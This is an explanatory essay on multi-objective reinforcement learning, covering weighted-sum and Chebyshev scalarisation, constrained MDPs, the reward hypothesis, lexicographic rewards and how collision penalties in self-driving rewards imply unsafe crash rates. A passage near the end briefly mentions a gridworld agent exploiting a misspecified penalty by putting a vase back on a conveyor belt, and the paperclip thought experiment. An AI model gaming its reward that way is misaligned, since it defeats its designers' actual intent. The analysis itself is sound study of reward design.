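| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The aim is to minimise the average time while completing more than 88% of missions. The best fixed plan, going out directly and returning indirectly, succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units on average (5.5 for the outward leg, plus 10 for the return leg in the 90% of missions that reach it). This plan is off the convex hull, so no weighted sum selects it.

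A learner that applies the 88% rule one decision at a time also chooses the wrong plan. At planet B, it picks the direct return, which is faster than the indirect one and meets the threshold with a 90% chance of success. At planet A, it then assumes a direct return. Going out directly would lower overall success to 81%, and teleporting would lower it to 76.5%, so only the indirect outward route is acceptable. The resulting plan, indirect out and direct back, also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 units, so the intended plan dominates it.

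Telling the learner what has happened so far doesn't help, since every ship that reaches B has completed the outward trip. The right choice at B depends on how many ships never arrive, which the history of a ship at B doesn't show. Vamplew and colleagues credit an earlier analysis of planning under uncertainty with identifying the problem. They suggest searching over whole policies, among other remedies, and note that randomising between two other plans would beat the intended one on both counts.

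### Keeping every trade-off

Another remedy is to postpone the choice of trade-off until after training. *Pareto Q-learning*, which Van Moffaert and Nowé introduced in 2014, stores a set of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single estimate. It records the immediate reward separately from the outcomes reachable afterwards, and discards any outcome that another one dominates. By the end of training, the starting state has a list of the available trade-offs, and a user picks one. At each step, the agent takes an action that can still achieve that trade-off, subtracts the reward it just received, and looks for the remainder in the next state. In Space Traders, all three return routes would stay on the list at B, so the intended plan would still be available at A.

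In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) compared this method with the two kinds of score on the original treasure map. They trained the weighted-sum and Chebyshev learners at eleven weight settings each, for 400,000 steps per setting, and averaged all results over ten random seeds. The discount factor was 0.9. The table includes the *hypervolume*, a standard quality measure. With two objectives, it is the area between the trade-offs found and a fixed bad result.

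| Method | Trade-offs found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

The weighted sum found only the two extremes but still scored 97% of the maximum hypervolume. Someone who looked only at hypervolume would hardly notice that every compromise was missing.

Pareto Q-learning missed only the treasure worth 24, which wasn't really a mistake, because discounting makes that treasure worse than the one worth 16 in both value and step penalty. At a discount factor of 0.9, the treasure worth 24 has a value of 6.78 at the start, and the penalty for the 13 steps to reach it is 7.46. The treasure worth 16 has a value of 6.89 and a penalty of 6.13. The discounted front contains only nine trade-offs, and the method found all of them. Van Moffaert and colleagues' Chebyshev learner had almost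 never found the treasure worth 24 either. They attributed this to the spacing of their weights, but discounting is enough to explain it.

The Chebyshev learner found only three trade-offs here, compared with eight in the earlier experiment. The two studies used different training lengths and exploration schedules, and Shah and Jeewa observed that their learners often found trade-offs but lost them later in training. Even if a score can in theory select every trade-off, that doesn't guarantee that a learner will converge to each one. Van Moffaert and Nowé also caution that Chebyshev Q-learning isn't guaranteed to reach a Pareto-optimal policy.

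In a larger gridworld with three objectives, Shah and Jeewa tried 64 weight settings and found 12 trade-offs with the weighted sum and 9 with the Chebyshev score. They couldn't run Pareto Q-learning there because its table stores a list for every state and action. Lists of varying length are also hard for neural networks to handle, and larger problems usually require neural networks.

### Choosing after training

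*A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (2021) argues that designers should see the available policies before choosing one. A designer who wants a power station to produce twice as much can't simply double the weight on output, because results may not change in proportion to the weights. If the designer can see all the potentially optimal policies, they can compare actual outputs and costs.

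Training a separate policy for each of many weights is the simplest way to build such a menu, but it can waste a lot of computing. On the original treasure map, eleven training runs with a weighted sum produce only two distinct policies. *SURF* (2026) notes that many nearby weights can give nearly identical outcomes, and presents a method for choosing weights that spread the results evenly along the front.

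A single policy can also cover many trade-offs if it takes the user's request as an input. In *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), the request is a target result, such as reaching a certain treasure within a certain time. This method found all ten points of a concave treasure map, while one of the two methods it was compared with found only the extremes. More often the input is the weights, which lets a user change the balance without retraining, much as effort settings do for some AI agents. But if the training score is a weighted sum, the user can still get only trade-offs on the convex hull.

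Combining weight inputs with a non-linear score should remove that limit, but recent results are mixed. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such policies to divide resources among the needs of a simulated city, using a smoothed version of the Chebyshev score. The policies did well when the front was smooth and bulged outwards, but struggled when it was concave and broken into separate pieces. In one problem, an objective earned nothing until production passed five units, and the agent often used resources on it without reaching that threshold, so they earned no reward.

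Jiang and colleagues also measured whether putting more weight on an objective leads to more of it, using an ordering score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 should mean no relationship. On three problems with 100 kinds of demand, the network design with the highest hypervolume had about four times the hypervolume of a simple network. But its ordering scores were 0.54 to 0.70, against 0.82 to 0.87 for the simple network. A user who raises the weight on an objective may therefore get less of it. The proof that a higher λ never raises the cost doesn't rule this out, because it applies to exact optima of a weighted sum, and these policies were neither exactly optimal nor trained on a weighted sum.

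Some trade-offs are missing because of how the policy is trained, not because of the shape of the front. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) found that many policies that take weights as input settle on one safe, average behaviour regardless of the weights. This happens partly because the objectives pull the network in opposing directions, as they did in 36 to 53% of training steps on the paper's robot-control tasks. Adding the objectives together early cancels much of what the network could have learned from each. The researchers kept linear weights but applied them only after limiting the size of each objective's update separately. They report that a single network trained this way covers the front better than earlier methods.

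They also added a training term that penalises the policy when two different weights produce behaviour that is too similar. This helps when the policy wrongly ignores its weights. On the original treasure map, it would penalise correct behaviour, because the best route under a weighted sum is the same for every λ from 0 to 6.83.

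## A spending limit that no fixed price enforces

Designers often know how much cost they can accept without knowing what a unit of it is worth. A family may want the warmest house it can have for 100 euros a month without knowing how much it would pay for one more degree. This is a *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the standard model behind reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds limits, so the task is to maximise P while keeping the expected C at or below some limit d.

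In the treasure hunt, no weight could select the compromises because they lay inside the convex hull. But even when the best policy under a spending limit lies on the edge of the hull, there may be no weight that singles it out.

### Moving one time in three

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives an example with two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns a main reward of 1 and a second reward of −1. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns 1 of each reward. The agent has to maximise the main reward while keeping the average of the second at zero or above.

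The second reward works like a budget. Moving right spends 1, and starting on the right brings in 1. P is the main reward and C is net spending, which must not exceed zero. Suppose that 75% of episodes start on the left and that γ = 0, so only the first step counts. If the agent stays left with probability p, then

P = 0.75(1 − p) + 0.25

C = 0.75(1 − p) − 0.25

Spending is within the limit when p is at least 2/3. Since P falls as p rises, the best policy is to stay with probability exactly 2/3.

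| Policy on the left | P | C |
|---|---|---|
| always move | 1 | 0.5 |
| move one time in three | 0.5 | 0 |
| never move | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Now replace the limit with a price. The weighted sum is

P − λC = 0.75(1 − p)(1 − λ) + 0.25(1 + λ)

The policy affects only the first term. If λ is below 1, the agent always moves and exceeds the limit. If λ is above 1, it never moves and earns 0.25, half of what the limit allows. If λ is exactly 1, the first term is zero and every policy scores 0.5, so the agent has no incentive to choose the right mixture over any other.

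On a graph of P against C, the three policies lie on a straight line. A ruler at the same slope touches the whole line, and at any other slope it touches only one end.

Mixing would have helped in the treasure hunt too. A submarine that goes to the richest treasure in 13 episodes out of 18, and to the nearest in the other 5, averages 14 steps and almost 90 points. The treasure 14 steps away is worth only 50. But the submarine never makes a 14-step journey, so mixing suits only a designer who cares about averages. The two-state agent also meets its limit only on average. It exceeds the limit whenever it moves, and the episodes that start on the right offset the excess.

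The right mixture depends on the probability β that an episode starts on the left. When β is above 0.5, the agent should stay with probability (2β − 1)/β, which is 1/3 at β = 0.6 and 8/9 at β = 0.9, although nothing about the left state has changed. With an ordinary reward, some deterministic policy is always best from every starting point.

A designer may not want an agent that acts at random, because its decisions can be hard to explain or account for. Szepesvári gives the example of a website where a dice roll decides what each customer sees. In the two-state problem, however, ruling out randomness halves the reward for any β between 0.5 and 1. It can also make the problem much harder to solve. Feinberg proved in 2000 that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. If the agent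 may randomise, and all the rewards share one discount factor, the problem becomes a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem with efficient solvers. Little randomness is needed, since with one limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state.

### Letting the price move

Linear programming requires a model of the environment and a list of its states, which designers of larger systems rarely have. They often use the *Lagrange multiplier method* instead, which adjusts λ during training. It alternates between two updates:

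- change the policy to increase P − λC
- replace λ with max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here η is a small step size. The price rises while spending is over the limit and falls while it is under, but never goes below zero, since a negative price would reward spending. Engineers also use this rule to train language models to be helpful within a limit on harm.

The method treats the problem as a game. One player chooses the policy to maximise P − λ(C − d), and the other chooses λ to minimise it. If the policy breaks the limit, the score falls without bound as λ grows. If the policy meets the limit, the lowest possible score is P, at λ = 0. The policy with the best worst-case score is therefore the one with the highest P among those that meet the limit.

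The two updates can cycle without converging. In the two-state problem, take η = 0.1 and suppose the agent finds the best policy for each new price before the price changes again. At λ = 0.98 the agent always moves and overspends by 0.5, so λ rises to 1.03. The agent then never moves and underspends by 0.25, so λ falls to 1.005 and then to 0.98, and the cycle repeats. Over each three-round cycle, the agent moves in one round and its average spending equals the limit, so its average behavior is correct. But a designer who saves the policy from any single round gets one that either always moves or never moves.

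Szepesvári argues that λ should adapt faster than the policy. He simulated a problem with one state and two actions, in which the agent should choose each action half the time. When the policy's step sizes shrank as 1/k and λ's as 1/√k, where k is the number of updates, the policy settled on the right mixture. When he swapped the step sizes, λ settled but the policy kept swinging between its extremes. He noted that nearly all the papers that used two speeds had made λ the slower one. A slower λ is convenient because designers can reuse any existing learning algorithm for the policy.

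Even the version that worked oscillated and converged slowly, and he had not seen a complete proof that it always converges. Common remedies are averaging over past policies or adding a penalty for breaking the limit. Researchers at DeepMind who trained robots this way also found the method unstable. The oscillations shrank when they gave the neural network the limit as an input and trained it on many limits at once.

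### Why the final price does not work alone

Training a new agent with an ordinary algorithm, using the settled value of λ as a fixed weight, can produce the wrong policy. Szepesvári calls relying on this method the scalarisation fallacy. In the two-state problem, λ settles at 1, and at that weight every policy is optimal, including both the intended policy and the one that always moves. Standard algorithms usually return a deterministic policy, and both deterministic policies are wrong here.

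He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each option a third of the time, Alice's average winnings are zero whatever she does, so she might as well always play rock. But then Bob could switch to paper and win every time. Alice has a reason to mix her choices only because Bob might adapt. Similarly, once λ stops changing, a policy can overspend without λ rising in response.

The heating example has the same problem. Suppose the cost limit is 4, between the costs of moderate heating (P = 6, C = 3) and full heating (P = 10, C = 6). The best policy uses full heating in a third of episodes and moderate heating in the rest, for an average P of 7.3. The multiplier settles at 4/3, the weight at which full and moderate heating tie. If the limit were 3, the best policy would always use moderate heating, and any fixed weight between 4/3 and 2 would select it.

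A fixed weight can also work when the agent can vary its actions smoothly, as a heat pump can vary its power. If the front curves at every point, each trade-off has its own weight, and the final λ is the right one, but only for the conditions in training. In a colder winter, the same λ leads to a different bill, and the designer would have to find a new λ to stay within the limit.

### What a single reward can rank

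Instead of using a weighted sum as the reward, a designer could give every action in every state its own number, chosen to produce the right behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this extra freedom does not help if the reward has to reproduce a complete ranking of policies.

A rule such as "Maximise P, but keep C below 10" ranks all policies by their returns on several rewards. A *Markov reward* is a single number that depends only on the current state and action. The theorem is that if some Markov reward ranks the policies in the same order as the rule, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

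The proof uses the fact that a policy's return depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. Each return is a linear function of these frequencies, found by multiplying each one by the reward for that action in that state and adding the results. Since the rule depends only on the original returns, it must rank two policies with identical original returns equally, which means they have the same return under the new reward. Skalse and Abate show that a linear function with this property must be a weighted sum of the original returns. Harsanyi proved a similar result in economics in 1955, showing that a group's welfare must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

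Many sensible objectives, such as judging a policy by its worst result, therefore have no equivalent reward. Suppose a heating system serves two flats. Always heating the same flat gives it a comfort score of 10 and the other flat 0, while choosing a flat at random each day gives both an average of 5. Judged by the lower average, the random policy scores 5 and always heating the same flat scores 0. But under a weighted sum, a half-and-half mixture always scores the average of the two policies it mixes, so it can't beat both.

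A weighted sum cannot express a spending limit, for the same reason. In the two-state problem, moving one time in three is better than always moving, which breaks the limit, and better than never moving, which earns less. A weighted sum can only rank it between the other two or make all three equal. The theorem also rules out objectives that count how many of several thresholds a policy meets.

A weighted sum also generally can't enforce strict priorities, such as a rule that safety comes first and task reward only breaks ties. However heavily the sum weights safety, a slightly less safe policy will score higher if its gain in task reward is large enough. Because policies can randomise, the difference in safety can be arbitrarily small while the difference in reward stays large. The exceptions to these results are cases where the rule makes little difference, such as a limit that every policy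 meets.

Skalse and Abate found a similar restriction for attitudes to risk. A cautious designer might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent such caution by applying a curved function to the return, so that each further unit is worth less. But when γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward adds up to a curved function of the original return across all sequences of states and actions.

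### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies, but a designer may care only about the best one. A designer can make any one deterministic policy optimal if its choices depend only on the current state, for example by giving a reward of 1 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. To get the treasure worth 50, the designer can reward only that treasure.

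This requires knowing the answer in advance, which defeats much of the purpose of learning. It also doesn't help with the two-state problem. A policy that randomises can be optimal for a Markov reward only if the actions it mixes are equally good, so it is never the only optimal policy.

Skalse and Abate focus on how a reward ranks policies because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. That is a good reason to want a reward that does more than identify the best policy, but a reward could still work well if it misranked many policies that training would never produce. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer loses by using the best available approximation.

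### Is one reward enough?

These results bear on an older dispute. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and argued that maximising reward can account for intelligence. They imagined an agent that earns 1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and even build a company. They wrote that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

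In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that a single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with only one entry. They pointed out that weighted sums miss trade-offs in concave regions of the Pareto front and can't express strict priorities. An agent that sees only the total also has little information for adapting when priorities change, while one that sees each reward separately can learn policies for other trade-offs in advance.

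Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, which matter on different timescales. This example partly supports the other side, because selection on a single criterion did produce animals with several drives. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent trained on one reward could in theory develop several internal objectives, but they argue that building them in is more practical. They also agree that a single reward is enough for some abilities, including imitation.

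Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Silver and colleagues asked whether maximising one reward could produce intelligence, and the theorem about rankings does not settle that. The theorem does count against their remarks about what a single reward can represent. One Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several returns only through a weighted combination of them, and the usual forms of risk aversion require the reward to depend on what the agent has already earned.

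The two groups also differ on safety. Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips consumes all available resources. They argue that separate objectives would make a system's decisions easier to explain and correct, but acknowledge that they would not guarantee control of a superhuman system. Their argument seems plausible when people have chosen the right objectives. But separating the rewards would not have stopped the gridworld agent from putting the vase back on the conveyor belt, since its penalty measured the wrong thing.

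### Five conditions

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out exactly what has to be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over *histories*, the sequences of observations and actions an agent might go through, including gambles between histories. They proved that a Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if its preferences meet five conditions:

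- *Completeness*: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, it stays better when each is mixed with the same chance of C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor for that step.

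Von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced the first four axioms in the 1940s to justify maximising expected utility. Those four are enough to score every history, but the reward for a step could still depend on everything that came before it. The fifth axiom removes that dependence. The discount factor may vary from step to step, whereas most systems use a single γ.

A spending limit violates the independence axiom. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent must maximise one reward while keeping the average of a second at zero or above. Option C earns 0 of the main reward and 1 of the second.

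| Option | Main reward | Second reward | Meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | no |
| half A, half C | 0.25 | 0.5 | yes |
| half B, half C | 0.5 | 0 | yes |

A is better than B because B exceeds the spending limit. When each is mixed with C, the mixture containing B is better, because the surplus from C covers B's overspending.

Whether this is irrational depends on what the limit is for. A family with a monthly electricity budget can sensibly save on mild days and spend more on cold ones. If the limit is on injuries, it is much less clear that unusually safe days should make up for dangerous ones. A designer who wants a limit like the electricity budget has a reasonable goal that fails one of the five conditions, so the reward hypothesis does not cover it.

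The fifth condition fails when the value of an action depends on what the agent does elsewhere. Suppose a robot may keep left in both of two corridors or keep right in both, but must not switch sides. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must value left and right equally in each corridor, which makes switching sides optimal too. Abel and colleagues gave an example with this structure in 2021, and later showed that adding information to the state can solve the problem. Here, the robot could remember which side it chose first. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats rewards as a language for describing goals, and also concludes that Markov rewards have limited expressive power.

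### Rewards with strict priorities

Giving up continuity instead of independence leads to a different kind of reward. Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences that meet the other three of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions can still be represented numerically, though each outcome may need a list of numbers instead of a single one. The first entries that differ determine which of two lists ranks higher, as in alphabetical order. Such rewards are called *lexicographic*.

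Hausner's theorem leaves open how long the list must be. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) found a simple condition under which two entries are enough. They assume that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. This breaks continuity, because no gamble that includes the disaster can be as good as a disappointing but safe outcome. They assume continuity still holds among safe outcomes.

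Under these assumptions, the first entry is the probability of staying safe, minus 1. The second is the average reward over all episodes, with unsafe episodes counted as 0 even if they earned reward before the disaster. For example, a policy with a 99% chance of safety and an average reward of 5 in safe episodes has the entries −0.01 and 4.95. It ranks below a completely safe policy that earns 1, whose entries are 0 and 1.

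Shakerinava and colleagues also proved that if every entry in the reward has a discount factor below 1, a lexicographic problem has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. A constrained problem may not have one. The safety entry in their own two-part reward has no discounting, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover that reward.

Lexicographic rewards, constraints and fixed penalties can lead an agent to take different routes. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach a target on the far side of an unsafe area. With a fixed penalty, the agent cuts through part of the area because the route is shorter. A constraint that permits some risk can have the same result. With a lexicographic reward, or a constraint that permits no risk, the agent goes all the way around.

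They acknowledge that strict priorities suit only objectives that nobody would trade off, and that such cases may be rare. Actions usually differ slightly in risk. If one route has an accident risk of one in a million and another of 1.1 in a million, the lexicographic agent takes the safer route even if it is ten times as long. Wray and colleagues addressed this in 2015 with an algorithm that allows a set amount of slack on each objective before considering the next. The designer must decide how much safety the agent may give up, but can state it as a probability instead of a price.

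## The price of a collision in driving rewards

A typical reward function for a self-driving car adds points for speed or progress and subtracts a fixed number, such as 10 or 100, for a collision. The size of that penalty implies an acceptable probability of collision, which designers seldom work out. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, showed how to convert the penalty into kilometres driven per collision, so that designers can compare the result with the record of human drivers.

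### The indifference point

The method needs a good outcome, a bad outcome and an intermediate one that is guaranteed. Knox and colleagues chose a successful trip, a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and staying parked. Driving is then a gamble between success and a crash, while staying parked avoids the gamble.

The first step is to calculate the return G of each outcome. The second is to find the probability of success p at which the gamble is worth exactly as much as parking:

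G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

The last step turns p into a distance. At that probability the car completes p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in the crash adds half a trip more:

distance per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The reward favours driving if the car crashes less often than this, and parking if it crashes more often.

In a simple example that Isele and colleagues published in 2018, a simulated car had to turn at an intersection. It earned 1 for getting through, lost 10 for a collision and lost 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful turn takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres, and that a car that stays parked waits until the 20-second time limit.

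| Outcome | Time penalty | Other reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Parked | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Crash halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |

The gamble equals parking when p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. That is five successful turns per crash, or one collision every 110 metres. (Knox and colleagues left out discounting. With the discount factor used in training, 0.99 per step, the figure would be about seven turns.)

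A collision penalty ten times the size of the bonus can still favour risky driving. Each successful turn scores 1.8 more than parking, and a crash scores only 9.1 less, so about five successful turns make up for one crash. The result also depends on the time limit. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at intersections where the car's view was blocked. With that limit and everything else unchanged, a parked car would score −3, and driving with a collision every 47 metres would score no worse than parking. The collision penalty would still be 10, but the longer wait would lower the score for parking, so a crash would lose less by comparison.

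### Nine reward functions and a drunk teenager

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers, examined 10 in depth and could do the calculation for 9. Seven failed before probabilities came into it, because their rewards scored the trip with a crash higher than staying parked. In one of them, a roundabout task, the car earned its speed in metres per second every tenth of a second and lost 10 for a collision. At 5 metres per second, two-tenths of a second of driving pays for the crash. The trip that ended in a crash scored 601.5 and parking scored −50. (Another of the seven was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

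Knox and colleagues took their crash rates for human drivers from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017). It lists 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles among American drivers aged 16 and 17, and 315 among those in their fifties. They divided the teenagers' distance per crash by 37 to estimate the distance for teenagers who are legally drunk. The table compares these drivers with the two reward functions that passed the first test.

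| Driver or reward function | Kilometres per collision |
|---|---|
| Intersection reward | 0.11 |
| Reward for driving through crowds | 1.02 |
| Drunk drivers aged 16–17 (rough estimate) | 3,000 |
| Drivers aged 16–17 | 112,000 |
| Drivers aged 50–59 | 511,000 |

All nine rewards allowed driving less safe than a drunk teenager's. Knox and colleagues wrote that a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager and still be acceptable under the strictest reward, though these figures put the ratio nearer 3,000.

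The comparison is rough because the human figures leave out unreported crashes, and turning at an intersection is riskier than driving an average 20 metres of road. But those differences can't plausibly explain a millionfold gap between the crash rate implied by the intersection reward and that of sober teenagers. To close the gap, the collision penalty would have to be about 10 million instead of 10.

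A large penalty isn't enough by itself, either. The reward for driving through crowds deducted over 2,300 points for a collision at the car's usual speed, 120 for waiting out the two-minute limit, and 31 for a successful trip. Each successful trip therefore scored 89 points better than waiting, so about 25 of them made up for one crash.

Designers have a reason to keep the collision penalty low, because a heavy one can leave a car motionless early in training, as it did some of the gridworld agents. *DriveMind* (2025) reports this outcome for rewards that penalise collisions and give no reward for progress. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the collision weight gradually to its true value. *CORAL* (2026) does change its weights between training stages, but it also raises the bonus for reaching the goal, which by itself makes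 the collision penalty smaller relative to that bonus.

### Newer driving rewards

Some recent work still sets low penalties for collisions. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives the car 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting another vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. If parking scores 0, three successful trips offset five collisions with pedestrians, counting only these terms. The reward also includes bonuses for speed and progress, which further favor driving over parking. Safeguards outside the reward, such as a separate limit on risk, could still keep collisions down.

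*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) avoids one of the problems Knox and colleagues found. It scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds and gives any stretch with a collision a total of −5, regardless of the reward accumulated before the impact. Progress within a stretch therefore can't offset a crash at the end of it.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask and colleagues (2026) give each simulated car a random collision weight between 0 and 1 as an input, to fill the roads with different kinds of driver. At a weight of 1 and a speed of 10 metres per second, the penalty for a collision equals the reward for eight waypoints.

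Exact weights don't always matter. *Driving is a Game* (2025) found that varying the reward weights had little effect on its planner's performance in one set of difficult driving tests, but removing whole terms made performance noticeably worse. The weights tested may all have fallen in a range where the best behaviour stays the same, as it does for the thermostat when the weight is between 4/3 and 2.

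### Tuning until it looks right

Designers usually set these weights by trial and error rather than by working out how much a collision should count. Knox and colleagues heard from researchers on eight of the papers, and all had trained a car, watched it drive, adjusted the reward and repeated this until the behaviour was satisfactory. A weight chosen this way partly reflects the learning algorithm. If lowering the collision penalty gets an overly cautious car moving, the designer keeps the lower penalty, even though a better learning algorithm would need a higher one.

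Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this habit in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using a small gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's real task is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

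Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did the real task. They then changed one training setting and ranked the functions again. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 scored only 0.07, and those for two learning rates scored 0.11. Comparisons between four learning algorithms, using 107 reward functions, ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

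Chance differences between training runs also lower such scores, so the researchers retested the most extreme cases. Over 1,000 runs with one reward function, the agent stayed fed for about 94,000 of 400,000 steps at a discount factor of 0.8, and about 13,000 at 0.99.

They also watched 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher, spend an hour designing a reward for this task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one algorithm, one participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 and the submitted reward scored 1,031. This test of overfitting is lenient, because one better result with any of the three algorithms was enough to count.

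The more basic problem was that 53% of participants submitted a reward whose optimal policy failed the task in at least one layout. Most participants had ranked the four conditions by how good each one seemed. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. Under that reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step, because a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 a step.

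The roundabout reward has the same fault. The −10 penalty for a collision rightly outweighs the speed reward of 5 for a moment of driving, but the car receives the penalty once and the speed reward ten times a second.

Booth and colleagues studied only one gridworld, which they chose because its real goal was easy to measure. Designers of driving rewards usually have no such measure to check their rewards against. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a partial substitute, a score for how closely a reward function's ranking of sample drives matches a person's.

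### Fitting weights to comparisons

If designers are bad at choosing weights, perhaps a computer should infer them from people's choices. Governments similarly infer the value of a statistical life from what people will pay to reduce risk. If people will pay $116 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they value one statistical life at $11.6 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation used in 2020. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of a driving reward in money, which would make separate weights unnecessary.

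Designers can also fit the weights directly to people's comparisons. Suppose P is minutes saved and C is the expected number of collisions. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million risk of a collision to save ten minutes has a λ of at most 10 million minutes per collision. If they refuse the same saving at a risk of 1 in 100,000, their λ is at least 1 million. A well-chosen question rules out half of the remaining values, so ten more such questions would narrow the range from 9 million to about 9,000.

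Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, extend this to many weights. Let the vector x list a trip's measured outcomes, such as its duration and cost, and let w list their weights. A person who prefers trip A to trip B implies that

w · (x_A − x_B) ≥ 0

Each answer cuts the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no answers, so n weights have only n − 1 unknowns. Shi and Knox invent each pair of trips so that the cut passes through the middle of the remaining region. As a result, the number of questions needed for a given precision grows only slightly faster than the number of weights.

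Each new question splits only the weights that fit every earlier answer, so a person's answers can never contradict one another. One mistaken answer can exclude the person's true weights, and no later answer will reveal the mistake. Mistakes seem likely when the questions are about tiny risks, and Shi and Knox expect non-experts to struggle with unfamiliar hypotheticals.

Statistical methods allow for mistakes. The usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

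1/(1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

where R is the reward of the whole trip. The computer looks for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. Liu, Kong and Zhang, in *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration* (2026), had a language model write several small reward functions for a robot and fitted their weights to human preferences. The resulting robots roughly matched an expert-designed reward on two tasks and beat it on a third.

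Well-chosen weights can't make up for a poor measurement. Shi and Knox's example measurement for "minimise collisions" is peak acceleration or jerk, which would also penalise the hard braking that prevents a collision.

### What behaviour leaves open

Watching people drive avoids hypothetical questions, but the same behaviour is often consistent with many different weights. Someone who always chooses moderate heating in the thermostat example shows only that their λ is between 4/3 and 2. Lu, Mannion and Mason had the same problem with a version of the treasure hunt in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Each best route was consistent with an interval of weights, so they counted any inferred weight in the right interval as correct.

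That is good enough for copying the behaviour in the same setting, but it may not be elsewhere, because two weights that produce the same driving on one road can produce different driving on another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that real demonstrations are noisy and that the measured features inevitably miss things the expert cared about.

The penalty for a collision is especially hard to set this way. Drivers in their fifties have a reported crash about once every half a million kilometres, so most recordings contain none. Careful driving shows that the driver strongly wants to avoid collisions, but many penalties could produce it.

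*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fitted weights to ten pairs of people driving small vehicles next to each other. These weights predicted the drivers' choices better than equal weights did. But each choice covered a single instant, so the fit missed problems that build up over time, such as the pair swapping sides or spinning in place. The final planner therefore uses different values for several of the weights.

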